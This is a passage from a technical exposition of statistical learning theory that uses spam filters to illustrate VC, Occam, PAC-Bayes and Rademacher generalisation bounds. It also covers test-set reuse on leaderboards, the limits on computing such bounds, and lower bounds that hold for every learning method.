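At a million emails the last two are almost equal. If the programmers switch to 64 bits, the union bound over stored numbers gets worse, but the VC bounds stay the same because the precision of the settings hardly changes which patterns the filters can produce.

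Leboeuf and colleagues tightened the argument itself. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with the exact probabilities for drawing errors from a fixed pool without replacement (the *hypergeometric* distribution) and inverted them, much as Langford inverts the binomial tail. They also let the ghost sample be larger than the real one, and found that at low error rates a ghost sample about four times as large works best. For d = 50 and 2,000 examples without a single error, their upper bound on the true risk is 16.5%, against 37% from Vapnik's version.

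Other researchers worked on removing the logarithmic factor ln(2em/d). A technique called chaining does this and gives a bound of order √(d/m), the best possible for a bound of this kind. But the constants are so large that the improvement doesn't help with real data sets. Leboeuf and colleagues calculated that one such bound is tighter than Vapnik's only when the sample has around 10^335 examples for each unit of VC dimension.

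### Choosing the filter with the fewest errors

So far the bounds limit the true risk of the chosen filter but do not compare it with the other filters in H. For *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which chooses the filter in H with the fewest errors on the sample, the comparison takes three lines. Let ĥ be the chosen filter and h* the filter in H with the lowest true risk, which nobody can identify. Let ε₁ be the added term in the bound that holds for the whole class, and ε₂ Hoeffding's term for a single filter.

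- L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε₁, because the uniform bound covers every filter in H, including ĥ.
- L_S(ĥ) ≤ L_S(h*), because no filter in H has fewer errors than ĥ.
- L_S(h*) ≤ L_D(h*) + ε₂, because h* depends on D but not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as to any filter fixed in advance.

Combining the three inequalities gives L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_D(h*) + ε₁ + ε₂. With a million filters, 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05 split evenly between the first and third inequalities, ε₁ is 2.96 percentage points and ε₂ is 1.36. With 95% confidence, the filter with the fewest errors on the sample has a true error rate at most 4.32 points above that of the best filter in the class.

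The argument holds for any D, so finite classes and classes of finite VC dimension are learnable in the agnostic sense. Sutherland presents this as part of a larger theorem. For classifiers with two labels, the following conditions are equivalent: H has a finite VC dimension, empirical and true risk converge uniformly over H, ERM learns H, and some method learns H. The last condition is surprising because it means that no method can learn a class that ERM cannot. If the VC dimension is infinite, every method fails at each sample size for some D, as a later section explains. In practice, makers rarely run ERM exactly, because finding the filter with the fewest errors can take too much computation. The uniform bound still limits the true risk of whatever filter they choose, but the comparison with h* needs an extra allowance for the errors they failed to remove.

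As the class grows, ε₁ grows and L_D(h*) shrinks, so the makers face a tradeoff. With only ten filters, they can find out quite reliably which is best, but all ten may be poor. Adding a million more makes it more likely that the class contains a good one, but also that a poor one looks good by luck on 10,000 emails.

### Test sets that people use more than once

The same problem returns on the test set as soon as we use its scores to choose between classifiers. As Seldin puts it, "It's not about how you call it, it's about how you use it!" We can either keep fresh data unused until we have chosen a classifier or correct the bound for the choice.

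The correction is small if the choice is *non-adaptive*, meaning that people fix all the candidates before anyone sees a score. Then H is the list of candidates, and the union bound applies. With 10,000 test emails and a winner that makes 200 errors, the limit rises from 3.2% to 3.4% for two candidates and to 4.2% for 1,000. On a public leaderboard, people submit models, see their scores and then submit new ones. This choice is *adaptive* because new candidates depend on earlier scores, and correcting for the number of submissions is no longer enough.

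A classifier chosen after seeing the test data can score far above its true accuracy. Suppose a competitor who knows nothing about spam submits 1,000 filters that guess at random. On 10,000 test emails, each scores a little above or below 50%, typically by less than half a point. The competitor reverses every filter that scored below 50%, then submits one more filter that takes the majority vote of the thousand. Each of the thousand is now slightly better than chance on the test set, and combining these small advantages makes the vote right on about 60% of the test emails. On new mail it is right on 50%. The gap is ten points, whereas the union bound for 1,001 filters fixed before seeing the test data is only 2.2.

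The union bound gives the wrong answer because the final filter was not specified before the scores came in. It could have been any of 2^1,000 filters, depending on which guessers the competitor reversed. A union bound over all of them allows a gap of 19 points, which covers the ten-point gap. So the bound should count every filter that the feedback could have led to.

The organiser of a leaderboard can limit that number by restricting the feedback. In the *Ladder*, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, the leaderboard shows a new score, rounded, only when a submission beats the best so far by a set margin. Otherwise the old best stays up. This defeats the trick above, because nearly all the random guessers fail to beat the best so far, so the competitor never learns which of them scored above 50%.

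*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* analyses an even stricter version, which returns one bit per submission: better than the best so far, or not. The submission that makes the seventh improvement depends on the test data only through the positions of the earlier improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so with at most 50 submissions, the second to seventh improvements can fall in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 test examples and 95% confidence overall, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. If the organiser showed full scores, there would be far more possible histories.

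The *reusable holdout*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in the same year, protects a wider range of questions. An analyst asks for a quantity, such as a filter's error rate, and the procedure computes it on both the training data and the holdout data. If the two values are close, the analyst gets only the training value and learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, which is itself noisy, the analyst gets the holdout value with random noise added. Only the second kind of answer uses up much of the holdout's capacity, so an analyst who rarely overfits can ask very many questions.

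To answer k adaptive questions of a general kind, any such procedure needs a test set that grows roughly as √k, whereas for k candidates fixed in advance the test set has to grow only as the logarithm of k. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies leaderboards that score each model on several criteria and report the best result so far for any weighting of the criteria that a user requests. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set has to grow only logarithmically with k. But if the number of criteria grows even as slowly as the logarithm of k, the √k requirement returns. Organisers who add more detailed score breakdowns to a leaderboard therefore lose some of the Ladder's protection.

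### How much overfitting researchers have found

Popular benchmarks have mostly not shown the damage from test-set reuse that the theory allows and that people expected for years. Researchers built new test sets for two heavily used labelled image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. According to Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on ImageNet. The models kept nearly the same order, however, and their new accuracies followed the old ones along an almost straight line. The usual explanation for the drop is therefore distribution shift rather than overfitting, because the new pictures were somewhat harder. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar result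 for Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Thousands of teams could tune their entries to a public leaderboard, yet a model's rank there was a very good guide to its rank on data that the organisers had kept private.

However, a correct ranking is a weaker result than a correct error rate. Reusing a test set could make every error rate on a leaderboard two percentage points too low without changing the ranking. The bounds in this section concern error rates.

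Fregonara and colleagues measured this effect by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks, two with image-like data and three with language tasks. They varied the *hyperparameters*, the settings chosen before training, such as how fast the model adjusts to its errors. In each run they trained 30 randomly chosen configurations, then picked one winner by its score on a validation set and another by its score on the test set. The second winner's test score is necessarily at least as high as the first's, and the difference measures how much choosing on the test set inflates the score. The scores were inflated on every benchmark, but often by less than the variation that came from splitting the data differently. In many cases both methods picked the same model, and the ranking of model types hardly changed when all of them had been tuned on the test set. However, comparing a model tuned on the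 test set with one tuned on validation data was unfair to the second.

This fits the theory. Thirty configurations drawn at random are a non-adaptive list, and ln 30 is only 3.4, so the union bound predicts a modest effect. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of years of adaptive submissions by people who read each other's papers. It also doesn't rule out deliberate exploitation. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a single model deliberately tuned to the test data reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting the properties of drugs.

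*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tests whether adaptive reuse does so little harm in ordinary research because successful recipes are short. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but if a few words can describe the final recipe, the scores could have led to only a limited number of recipes, and a union bound over short descriptions applies. The experiments used AI agents, which can be started afresh with no memory of the search. One agent developed a model using validation scores, another compressed the first agent's strategy into a short prompt, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data alone. Across eight data sets, prompts of 32 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) largely preserved the performance. In one language-modelling task, 16 tokens were enough but 8 were not. In a separate experiment, agents that received only the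 one-bit feedback did as well as agents that saw full scores, or better.

The guarantee for a 32-token prompt is much weaker than these results. With 50,000 possible tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound allows a gap of about 19 points, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including gibberish. The bound explains why short prompts should overfit less, but it allows far more overfitting than they show.

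The researchers could also make the agents overfit by giving them direct access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the resulting model's validation result was more than 10% better than its result on untouched data. Fresh agents working from short prompts could not reproduce these gains. Using failure to reproduce as a test for overfitting caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

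## What can be computed without knowing the distribution

Hoeffding's proof and the shuffling proof both use the worst case over all D, so the added term does not depend on D. The makers of the spam filter can therefore compute the whole bound from h, S, δ and a class or prior that they fixed in advance.

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, calls a bound that can be computed from the data an *empirical bound*. It gives a numerical guarantee, such as a true risk of at most 12% with 99% confidence. An *oracle bound* depends on the unknown distribution D, for example through the risk of the best filter in H, so it can't be computed. It can still show whether more data would help, which a guarantee of 12% does not.

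Empirical bounds differ mainly in what the added term depends on. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) sorts them by whether the term depends on the sample, on the hypothesis and on the learning algorithm.

### The class alone

ln|H| and the VC dimension depend only on H, so the added term is the same for every filter in H and every sample of a given size. For the hundred-word filters, it was 0.25 at 10,000 emails in Vapnik's version. It stays at 0.25 even if the firm receives the same ten messages over and over, or if the chosen filter ignores all but one of the hundred words.

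Valle-Pérez and Louis note that the VC bound is, up to a constant factor, the best bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the hypothesis class. A substantially better bound has to use the filter or the sample.

### The chosen filter: the Occam bound

The union bound in the previous section gave every filter the same share of δ. The makers can instead give each filter h a weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δ·P(h). The shares still add up to at most δ. The result is the *Occam bound*: with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

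L_D(h) ≤ p̄(k, m, δ·P(h)),

where k is the number of errors h makes on the sample and p̄ is the binomial tail inversion. In Hoeffding's looser form,

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Setting every weight to 1/|H| recovers the term ln|H|. The weighting P is called a *prior*, but Langford puts the word in quotation marks because the theorem holds whether or not P expresses anyone's beliefs.

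One way to choose P is to fix a language for describing filters, in which no complete description is the beginning of another. The weights 2^(−length in bits) then add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) is the length times ln 2. For a filter that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the added term at m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 is

√( (693 + 3) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.19.

If the filter makes 200 errors, its limit is 21% in this form and about 12% with the exact tail inversion.

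Two filters from the same class can now have different limits. A hundred-word filter with all its settings written out has a term of 0.33, as it did under the plain union bound. Suppose training leaves only ten words with nonzero scores. Stating how many words have nonzero scores takes about 7 bits, identifying them takes 44, and their scores and the threshold, at 32 bits each, take 352. The total is about 400 bits, which lowers the term to 0.12.

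The bound becomes vacuous when the description is too long. If a filter makes no errors on 10,000 emails, the exact limit on its true error rate is 6.7% for a description of 1,000 bits and 50% for one of about 10,000 bits, or one bit per email. A filter that memorises arbitrary labels needs a description at least that long.

The test-set bound needs no prior, but it uses up examples that could have trained the filter. Langford compared it with the Occam bound for decision trees on standard data sets, describing each tree by the sequence of choices the learning algorithm made while building it. The Occam bound used all the data for training, while the test-set bound used an 80/20 split. The Occam bound was sometimes tighter on the smaller data sets, and it was never vacuous.

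### Why nobody can improve the Occam bound in general

Langford proved that no formula in m, k, δ and P alone can give noticeably lower limits. The proof constructs a data distribution on which the Occam bound fails with probability close to δ. In the email version, a fair coin decides whether each message is spam, and each message carries one tag per filter. Filter i reads only tag i, which is wrong with probability p_i, independently of the other tags.

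Let p_i equal p̄(k, m, δ·P(i)), the limit the Occam bound gives filter i when it makes k errors. By the definition of the tail inversion, filter i makes k errors or fewer with probability δ·P(i). When it does, its true risk is at least as high as its limit. Because the tags are independent, these events rarely coincide, so the probability that at least one occurs is at least δ − δ². With δ = 0.05 that is 4.75%, compared with the 5% the bound allows.

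The construction depends on filters whose mistakes are unrelated. If instead all the filters in H label all mail alike, choosing between them does no harm, and the test-set bound applies to whichever one the makers pick. Tighter bounds are therefore possible, but only if they use more information, such as how similar the filters are.

Langford's proof works for any weights, so the theorem would still hold if the longest descriptions had the largest weights. This is why people dispute whether the Occam bound supports a preference for simple hypotheses, a question covered in a later section.

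### A learned distribution: PAC-Bayes

If word scores can be any real number, a smooth prior gives each filter a weight of zero, and the Occam bound becomes infinite. *PAC-Bayes bounds*, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid this by bounding the average risk over a distribution of filters. The makers fix a prior P, look at the data and then choose a distribution Q, called the *posterior*. For each incoming email, they draw a new filter from Q to classify it. L_D(Q) and L_S(Q) are the true and empirical risks of this randomised filter, averaged over filters drawn from Q.

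The added term depends on the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior, which extends the divergence between two coins to distributions over filters:

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ),

or roughly how much more weight Q gives to the filters it favours than P gave them. (For continuous distributions, Q(h) and P(h) are densities.) If the data change nothing and Q = P, it is zero. If P is uniform and Q is uniform over half of the filters, it is ln 2. If Q puts all its weight on one filter, it is ln(1/P(h)), the Occam term. In Langford's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

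L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln((m+1)/δ)) / 2m ).

Alquier proves a closely related bound in a few steps. For one fixed filter and any λ > 0, Hoeffding's argument shows that the mean of e^(λ(L_D(h) − L_S(h))) over samples is at most e^(λ²/8m). The same limit applies to the average over filters drawn from P. Because P does not depend on the sample, we can take that average first and the mean over samples afterwards. Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

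average over P of e^(λ(L_D(h) − L_S(h))) ≤ e^(λ²/8m) / δ.

It remains to get from P to Q. For any function g of the filters and any Q, the average of g over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^g over P. This holds because the difference between the two sides is itself a KL divergence, which is never negative. Putting λ(L_D(h) − L_S(h)) in place of g and dividing by λ gives

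L_D(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + λ/8m + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

The step from P to Q involves no probability, so on a good sample the inequality holds for every Q. The makers can therefore choose the Q that minimises the right-hand side. To get this Q, they multiply each filter's prior weight by e^(−λL_S(h)) and rescale, so that filters with few errors gain weight. They must fix λ in advance, a requirement that Langford's version removes by adding the ln(m+1) term.

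Langford's main application is to filters that add up word scores and block an email when the total is positive. The prior draws every score from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Training produces a set of scores, pictured here as an arrow w. Q uses the same bell curves, shifted by a distance μ in the direction of w. The divergence is then μ²/2, however many words the filter scores. With μ = 10 and 10,000 emails, the added term is 0.056 for a hundred words or a hundred thousand.

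The empirical risk L_S(Q) now depends on how clearly w classifies each email. The *normalised margin* is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and the arrow of the email's word counts, with a minus sign if w classifies the email wrongly. At μ = 10, the randomised filter misclassifies an email with a margin of 0.3 about 0.1% of the time, and one with a margin of 0.1 about 16% of the time. Raising μ to 30 reduces the error rate at a margin of 0.1 to about 0.1%, but increases the added term from 0.056 to 0.15. The bound holds for all values of μ simultaneously, so the makers can use the value that gives the lowest limit.

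These limits apply to the randomised filter, not to w itself. If the makers instead classify each email by a weighted vote of all the filters in Q, the vote can be wrong only when filters holding at least half of the weight are wrong, so its true risk is at most 2·L_D(Q).

### The emails in the sample: Rademacher complexity

Another kind of term measures how well H can fit pure noise on the emails in the sample. The makers throw away the labels and toss a fair coin for each email, writing σ_i = +1 or −1. They then look for the filter in H that agrees best with the coins. If filters answer +1 for spam and −1 otherwise, the *empirical Rademacher complexity* is

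R̂_S(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/m)·Σ σ_i·h(x_i) ],

where E is the mean over the coin tosses. A filter that matches 55% of the coins contributes 0.10. A class with one filter has a complexity of 0, and a class that can produce every labelling of m different emails has a complexity of 1. According to Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, bounds of this type are never much worse than VC bounds and can be considerably better.

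The firm that receives the same ten messages over and over shows the advantage of computing complexity from the sample. Suppose its sample contains 1,000 copies of each message, and H contains every possible filter, so that its VC dimension is infinite. A filter must give all copies of a message the same label, and heads and tails nearly balance in 1,000 coin tosses, so the best it can do is match the small majority for each message. This makes R̂_S(H) about 0.025. The calculation uses only the sample, so it requires no prior assumption that the mail is repetitive.

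With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + R̂_S(H) + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

For the repetitive firm the added terms come to 0.066. R̂_S(H) does not depend on the labels, so it cannot reflect how easy they are to learn. A class that can fit any labels on a varied sample has a complexity of 1, and therefore a vacuous bound, even if the correct rule is to block every email that contains one particular word.

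### Getting from the expected complexity to the empirical one

The proof first produces a bound containing the *expected* Rademacher complexity R_m(H), which is the mean of R̂_S(H) over samples of size m drawn from D. Computing it therefore requires knowing D. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* shows how to replace it using *McDiarmid's inequality*, which applies to any quantity that depends on m independent draws and changes by at most c when any one draw is replaced. The probability that such a quantity exceeds its mean by t or more is at most e^(−2t²/(mc²)), and the same bound holds for falling below the mean by t or more.

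The proof applies the inequality twice, with a failure probability of δ/2 each time:

1. The largest gap L_D(h) − L_S(h) in the class depends on the sample. Replacing one email changes every filter's empirical risk by at most 1/m, so the largest gap changes by at most 1/m too. With c = 1/m, it exceeds its mean by at most √(ln(2/δ)/2m), which is 0.0136 for 10,000 emails.
2. The mean of the largest gap is at most R_m(H). This follows from the ghost sample of the previous section. Swapping an email with its ghost counterpart leaves all probabilities unchanged, so we can let a coin decide each swap, and those coins are the random signs σ_i.
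3. R̂_S(H) also depends on the sample, and replacing one email changes it by at most 2/m. So R_m(H), its mean, is at most R̂_S(H) plus 2·√(ln(2/δ)/2m), or 0.0272.

If the makers knew R_m(H), they would need to add only √(ln(1/δ)/2m), or 0.012, to it. They add 0.041 to the empirical version. Not knowing D therefore adds a little under three percentage points to the bound at 10,000 emails, and about 0.3 points at a million.

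For some classes, the mean of R̂_S(H) over samples can be bounded for every D without estimating it from the sample. For the capital-letter filters, R̂_S(H) depends only on how the emails rank by their share of capitals. It is about 0.016 for any 10,000 emails with different shares, and smaller if some are tied. Its mean is therefore at most 0.016 for every D, and the total added term is 0.028. Vapnik's VC bound gives 0.038 for the same class.

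### Quantities that contain D

Some terms that depend on D have no computable substitute. The comparison of ERM with h*, the best filter in H, showed that the chosen filter's error rate is at most 4.32 percentage points higher, but L_D(h*) is unknown, so the makers cannot use this result to bound their own filter's error rate.

The prior in a PAC-Bayes bound must not depend on the sample, but it may depend on D, as *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) points out. For a given learning method, the prior that minimises the mean of certain PAC-Bayes bounds is the average of the posteriors the method would produce over all the samples D could generate. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) calls this the *oracle prior*. With it, the mean of KL(Q‖P) equals the *mutual information* between the sample and the learned filter, which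 measures how much the filter reveals, on average, about the sample that produced it. The mutual information is zero for a method that ignores its data and large for one that memorises it. Using the oracle prior would be valid, but only someone who knows D could write it down.

Olivier Catoni's *localisation* technique, which Alquier explains, makes part of this computable. It starts from a prior that favours filters with a low true risk, which nobody can compute. Catoni showed that, with high probability, the divergence from this prior is at most the divergence from a prior that favours filters with a low *empirical* risk, plus some extra terms. As with the Rademacher complexity, the sample replaces D, and the bound gets somewhat larger as a result.

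### Fixing the class or the prior before the data

All these bounds fail if the makers choose H or P after looking at the sample they use to evaluate the bound. Suppose they take the memorising filter, which makes no errors on the sample but has a true risk of 40%, and invent a language in which the one-bit description "0" stands for it. The Occam term becomes √((ln 2 + ln 20)/20,000), or 0.014, and they report an upper limit of 1.4% on the filter's risk.

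The formula for the bound does not show whether the class of functions was chosen after seeing the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit. The second function belongs to the class of all cubics, which has 130,321 members, far too many for three observations. But it also belongs to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which has only 361 members, as many as the class of straight lines. Ebtekar and colleagues built this small class by copying the terms x³ − 4x² from the function that had already fitted the data. They add that many students, when they first meet the theory, think of going further and choosing a class that contains only the fitted function.

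Both proofs fail if P depends on the sample. In the Occam bound, for a fixed P, the probability over random samples that a filter h violates its limit is at most δ·P(h). If P(h) changes with the sample, this no longer holds, and the total probability of a violation can exceed δ. The PAC-Bayes proof swaps the order of the average over P and the mean over samples, which is not valid when P depends on the sample.

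### Spending part of the sample on the prior

According to *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021), the prior only has to be independent of the examples used to compute the empirical risk. The makers can therefore split their emails, use one part to choose a prior by any method they like, and evaluate the bound on the other part, with m reduced to the size of that part. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) reports that Matthias Seeger was probably the first to do this.

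Suppose that with a prior centred on zero scores the divergence is 700. On all 10,000 emails, the added term is 0.19. Now suppose the makers train a filter on 5,000 of the emails, centre the prior on its scores, and continue training on all 10,000, which gives a posterior at a divergence of 50 from the prior. Only the other 5,000 emails count towards the bound, but the added term falls to 0.078. If the makers had stopped training after the first 5,000, the divergence would be zero, and the bound would be a slightly looser version of the test-set bound. Unlike the test-set bound, this method lets them also train the filter on the emails that evaluate it.

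Dziugaite and colleagues showed that splitting the sample can give a better bound than the oracle prior. In their example, a learning method goes through 100 training examples in steps of decreasing size, so the earliest examples, including their noise, influence the result most. The oracle prior gives a vacuous bound on average, because no prior fixed before the sample can anticipate that noise. When the prior may depend on the first 24 examples and the bound is evaluated on the other 76, the average bound is about 0.15. Splitting also gives some of the best bounds for the neural networks in a later section.

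There are two other ways to adapt the prior:

- **A list of priors.** The makers write down, say, 100 priors in advance, give each a share of δ and use whichever turns out best. This adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the numerator of the bound.
- **A private prior.** The makers use the whole sample, but choose the prior by a randomised procedure that hardly reacts to any single email. The condition is *differential privacy*: replacing one email may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^η. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* proves that the bound then still holds, with a correction that grows with η. At η = 0.05 and 10,000 emails, the correction has about the same effect as adding 20 to the divergence.

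### Computable in principle, hard in practice

A term that does not contain D may still be out of reach.

| Term | What it depends on | How hard it is to compute |
|---|---|---|
| ln\|H\| | The class | Easy |
| VC dimension | The class | Exact value can be intractable; upper limits are often easy |
| ln(1/P(h)) | The prior and the chosen filter | Easy for a given description; the shortest one may be impossible to find |
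| KL(Q‖P) | The prior and the posterior | Easy for bell curves; no usable formula for many training methods |
| R̂_S(H) | The class and the emails in the sample | Requires ERM on random labels |
| R_m(H), L_D(h*), mutual information | D | Impossible without D, though some have computable upper limits |

In the first three rows, an overestimate of the calculated quantity still gives a valid bound. Any upper limit on the VC dimension will therefore do. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that the exact VC dimension of neural networks is intractable but good limits on it are easy to compute. A needlessly long description of a filter gives a looser bound that is still correct, provided that the makers fixed the description language in advance.

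The Rademacher complexity is more dangerous to approximate, because the obvious shortcut underestimates it. Bartlett and Mendelson showed that one set of coin tosses is nearly enough to estimate it, but the makers must then find the filter in H that agrees best with the tosses. This is ERM on random labels, which is computationally hard for some classes, according to *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*. If the search misses the best filter, the estimate is too small and the bound may be false. Bartlett and Mendelson therefore derive upper limits for complicated classes from simpler ones. For instance, if simple filters cast weighted votes that produce a score between −1 and 1, the class of all such weighted votes has the same complexity as the class of simple filters.

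The divergence KL(Q‖P) is easy to calculate when the makers choose Q themselves, for example as a bell curve around the trained scores. It is much harder when Q is whatever distribution a training method produces. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, discuss bounds of this kind for *stochastic gradient descent* and Adam, the standard ways of training neural networks, which adjust the settings in small steps using a few examples at a time. The bounds contain either a divergence or a form of mutual information between the data and the path that the settings take during training. Leroux and colleagues call both essentially intractable for these methods, and write that the only known way around this is to assume that the training method is *stable*, meaning that replacing a few training examples hardly changes the losses along the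 path. The makers would then have to show that their own training method is stable before they could use the bound.

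## Why no bound can promise a low error for every target

The true risk can be large even when the generalisation gap is small. Suppose H contains only two filters, one that blocks everything and one that blocks nothing. With 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, the union bound limits the gap to 1.4 percentage points, but if half of all mail is spam, each filter has a true risk of 50%.

If H instead contains every possible filter, one of them makes no errors on the sample (unless the same email appears with two different labels), but the bound on the gap is then too large to guarantee anything. Ebtekar and colleagues describe this as a choice between ruling out overfitting, where a predictor does much worse on new data than on the sample, and ruling out underfitting, where it already does badly on the sample. Theory can't rule out both for every target.

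The makers may still get a low limit on the error from a particular sample, as they did with 200 errors in 10,000 emails. But they learn this only once they have the emails, and no theorem could have guaranteed beforehand that the limit would be low for every target labelling.

### Counting the targets that fit the data

In the example from Ebtekar and colleagues in the previous section, a function f assigns one of 19 values to each of 19 inputs, and we have observed it at the inputs 4, 8 and 11. Suppose we want to know f(0). Each of the 16 unobserved inputs could have any of the 19 values, so 19^16 functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Fixing f(0) = 0 leaves 15 inputs to vary, so 19^15 of these functions have f(0) = 0, and the same number have f(0) = 9 or any other value.

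Whatever a learning method predicts for f(0), it is therefore right for exactly one in 19 of the functions that fit. All 288 quintillion of these functions produce the same three observations, so the method can't tell them apart. In general, with N inputs, k labels and m observed inputs, k^(N−m) functions fit the data, and k^(N−m−1) of them agree with any given prediction at an unseen input. With two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", any prediction is right for half of the functions that fit.

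Testing doesn't avoid the counting argument. If we pick one of the fitting functions at random and test it on five more inputs, it passes with probability 1/19^5, about one in 2.5 million. We could keep picking until a function passes, but its values at the other 11 inputs would be as random as before.

Experience with earlier problems does not help either. Ebtekar and colleagues suppose that a learner has seen the complete solutions to many such problems and wants to predict the next one. There are 19^19 possible functions, about 2 × 10^24. If we treat each complete function as a single label attached to a problem number, the same counting argument applies. For each possible next function, equally many assignments of functions to problems fit the past solutions. The same paper restates the result as a toy model of evolution. Each creature is born with one function, and each day the environment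 tests all the creatures on one input and kills those that answer wrongly. After three days, every survivor answers those three inputs correctly. But if the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new input.

### A lower bound for every learning method

The count above allows every function as a target. A class with a finite VC dimension is smaller, and ERM learns it given enough examples. Sutherland proves a limit on how few examples can be enough:

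> Suppose H has VC dimension at least 2m. Then for every learning method there is a data distribution D, labelled without noise by some member of H, on which the method's true risk after m examples exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The proof lets an opponent choose the labels by tossing coins.

1. The opponent takes 2m emails that H shatters, makes them all equally likely and labels each one with a fair coin. Because H shatters the set, some filter in H matches all the labels.
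2. The makers' sample contains at most m different emails, so at least half of the 2m emails are missing from it.
3. The coin for a missing email is independent of everything the makers have seen, so their filter gets that email wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over the coins and the samples, the true risk is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
4. If the average over all labellings is at least 1/4, at least one labelling has a mean risk of 1/4 or more. The opponent uses that one.
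5. Let q be the probability that the risk exceeds 1/8 under this labelling. Since no risk is above 1, the mean is at most q + (1 − q)/8. The mean is at least 1/4, so q is at least 1/7.

Filters that score 20,000 words have a VC dimension of 20,001, so the theorem applies to them at 10,000 emails. No matter how the makers train such a filter, there is some rule of the same word-scoring kind that leaves them with at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate above 12.5%. That rule isn't hard for everyone, since a rival who happened to start with the right filter and ignored the data would make no errors.

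The opponent chooses D knowing both m and the method. A target on which the method has high error after 10,000 emails may be easy for it after 100,000, and the opponent would then have to choose another. If the class has infinite VC dimension, the opponent can always find one. For each D, the method may eventually reach low error, but no number of emails is enough for every D, so the class is not PAC learnable.

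For samples larger than half the VC dimension d, Sutherland's opponent gives nearly all the probability to one email and spreads the remaining (d − 1)/4m over d − 1 rare ones. The sample may well miss more than half of the rare emails, and the coin argument then applies to the missed ones. In the agnostic case the opponent also makes the labels of the rare emails noisy, with one label only slightly more likely than the other, so a method needs many copies of an email to find out whether "spam" or "not spam" is more likely.

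| Sample size | Labels | The method's true risk exceeds | With probability at least | Hundred-word filters (d = 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m ≤ d/2 | Noiseless, target in H | 1/8 | 1/7 | 12.5% at 50 emails |
| m > d/2 | Noiseless, target in H | (d − 1)/32m | 1/100 | 0.03% at 10,000 emails |
| Any | Possibly noisy | Best in H + √(d/320m) | 1/64 | Best + 0.56 points at 10,000 emails |

At 10,000 emails these lower limits are tiny, whereas Vapnik's upper limit on the gap for the same filters is 25 points. Both the 0.56 and the 25 shrink roughly as √(d/m), apart from a logarithmic factor, so no method can improve on ERM's worst case by much more than a constant factor. But that factor could be as large as 40, and the theorems don't determine where the worst case lies between the two limits.

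Each of these opponents must be free to choose how often each email turns up. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) addresses the common objection that real inputs are not spread evenly over a huge set. The paper replaces the even spread with a limit on the *Rényi entropy* of the inputs, roughly the logarithm of the number of inputs the distribution effectively covers. If the limit is low enough, the original theorem no longer applies. For example, an opponent restricted to ten messages can't hide much from makers who have seen 10,000 emails. But if the limit allows an even spread over K inputs, the opponent can still use the coin argument against anyone with K/2 examples or fewer.

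### Averaging over all targets

The theorems best known as "no free lunch" come from David Wolpert, who published them from 1992 onwards, and Cullen Schaffer, who in 1994 called a version of them a conservation law for generalisation performance. They concern averages over all targets, whereas Sutherland's theorem concerns the worst one. They also use a different measure of error, the *off-training-set risk*, which is a filter's error rate on emails that did not occur in the sample. Wolpert thinks this is the more natural measure of generalisation, since a method can label the emails in the sample correctly just by remembering them.

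Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, start with a person who tries to predict each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 deterministic ways of predicting, including "same as yesterday", "opposite of yesterday" and "always tasty". Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the time.

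The general theorem has the same form:

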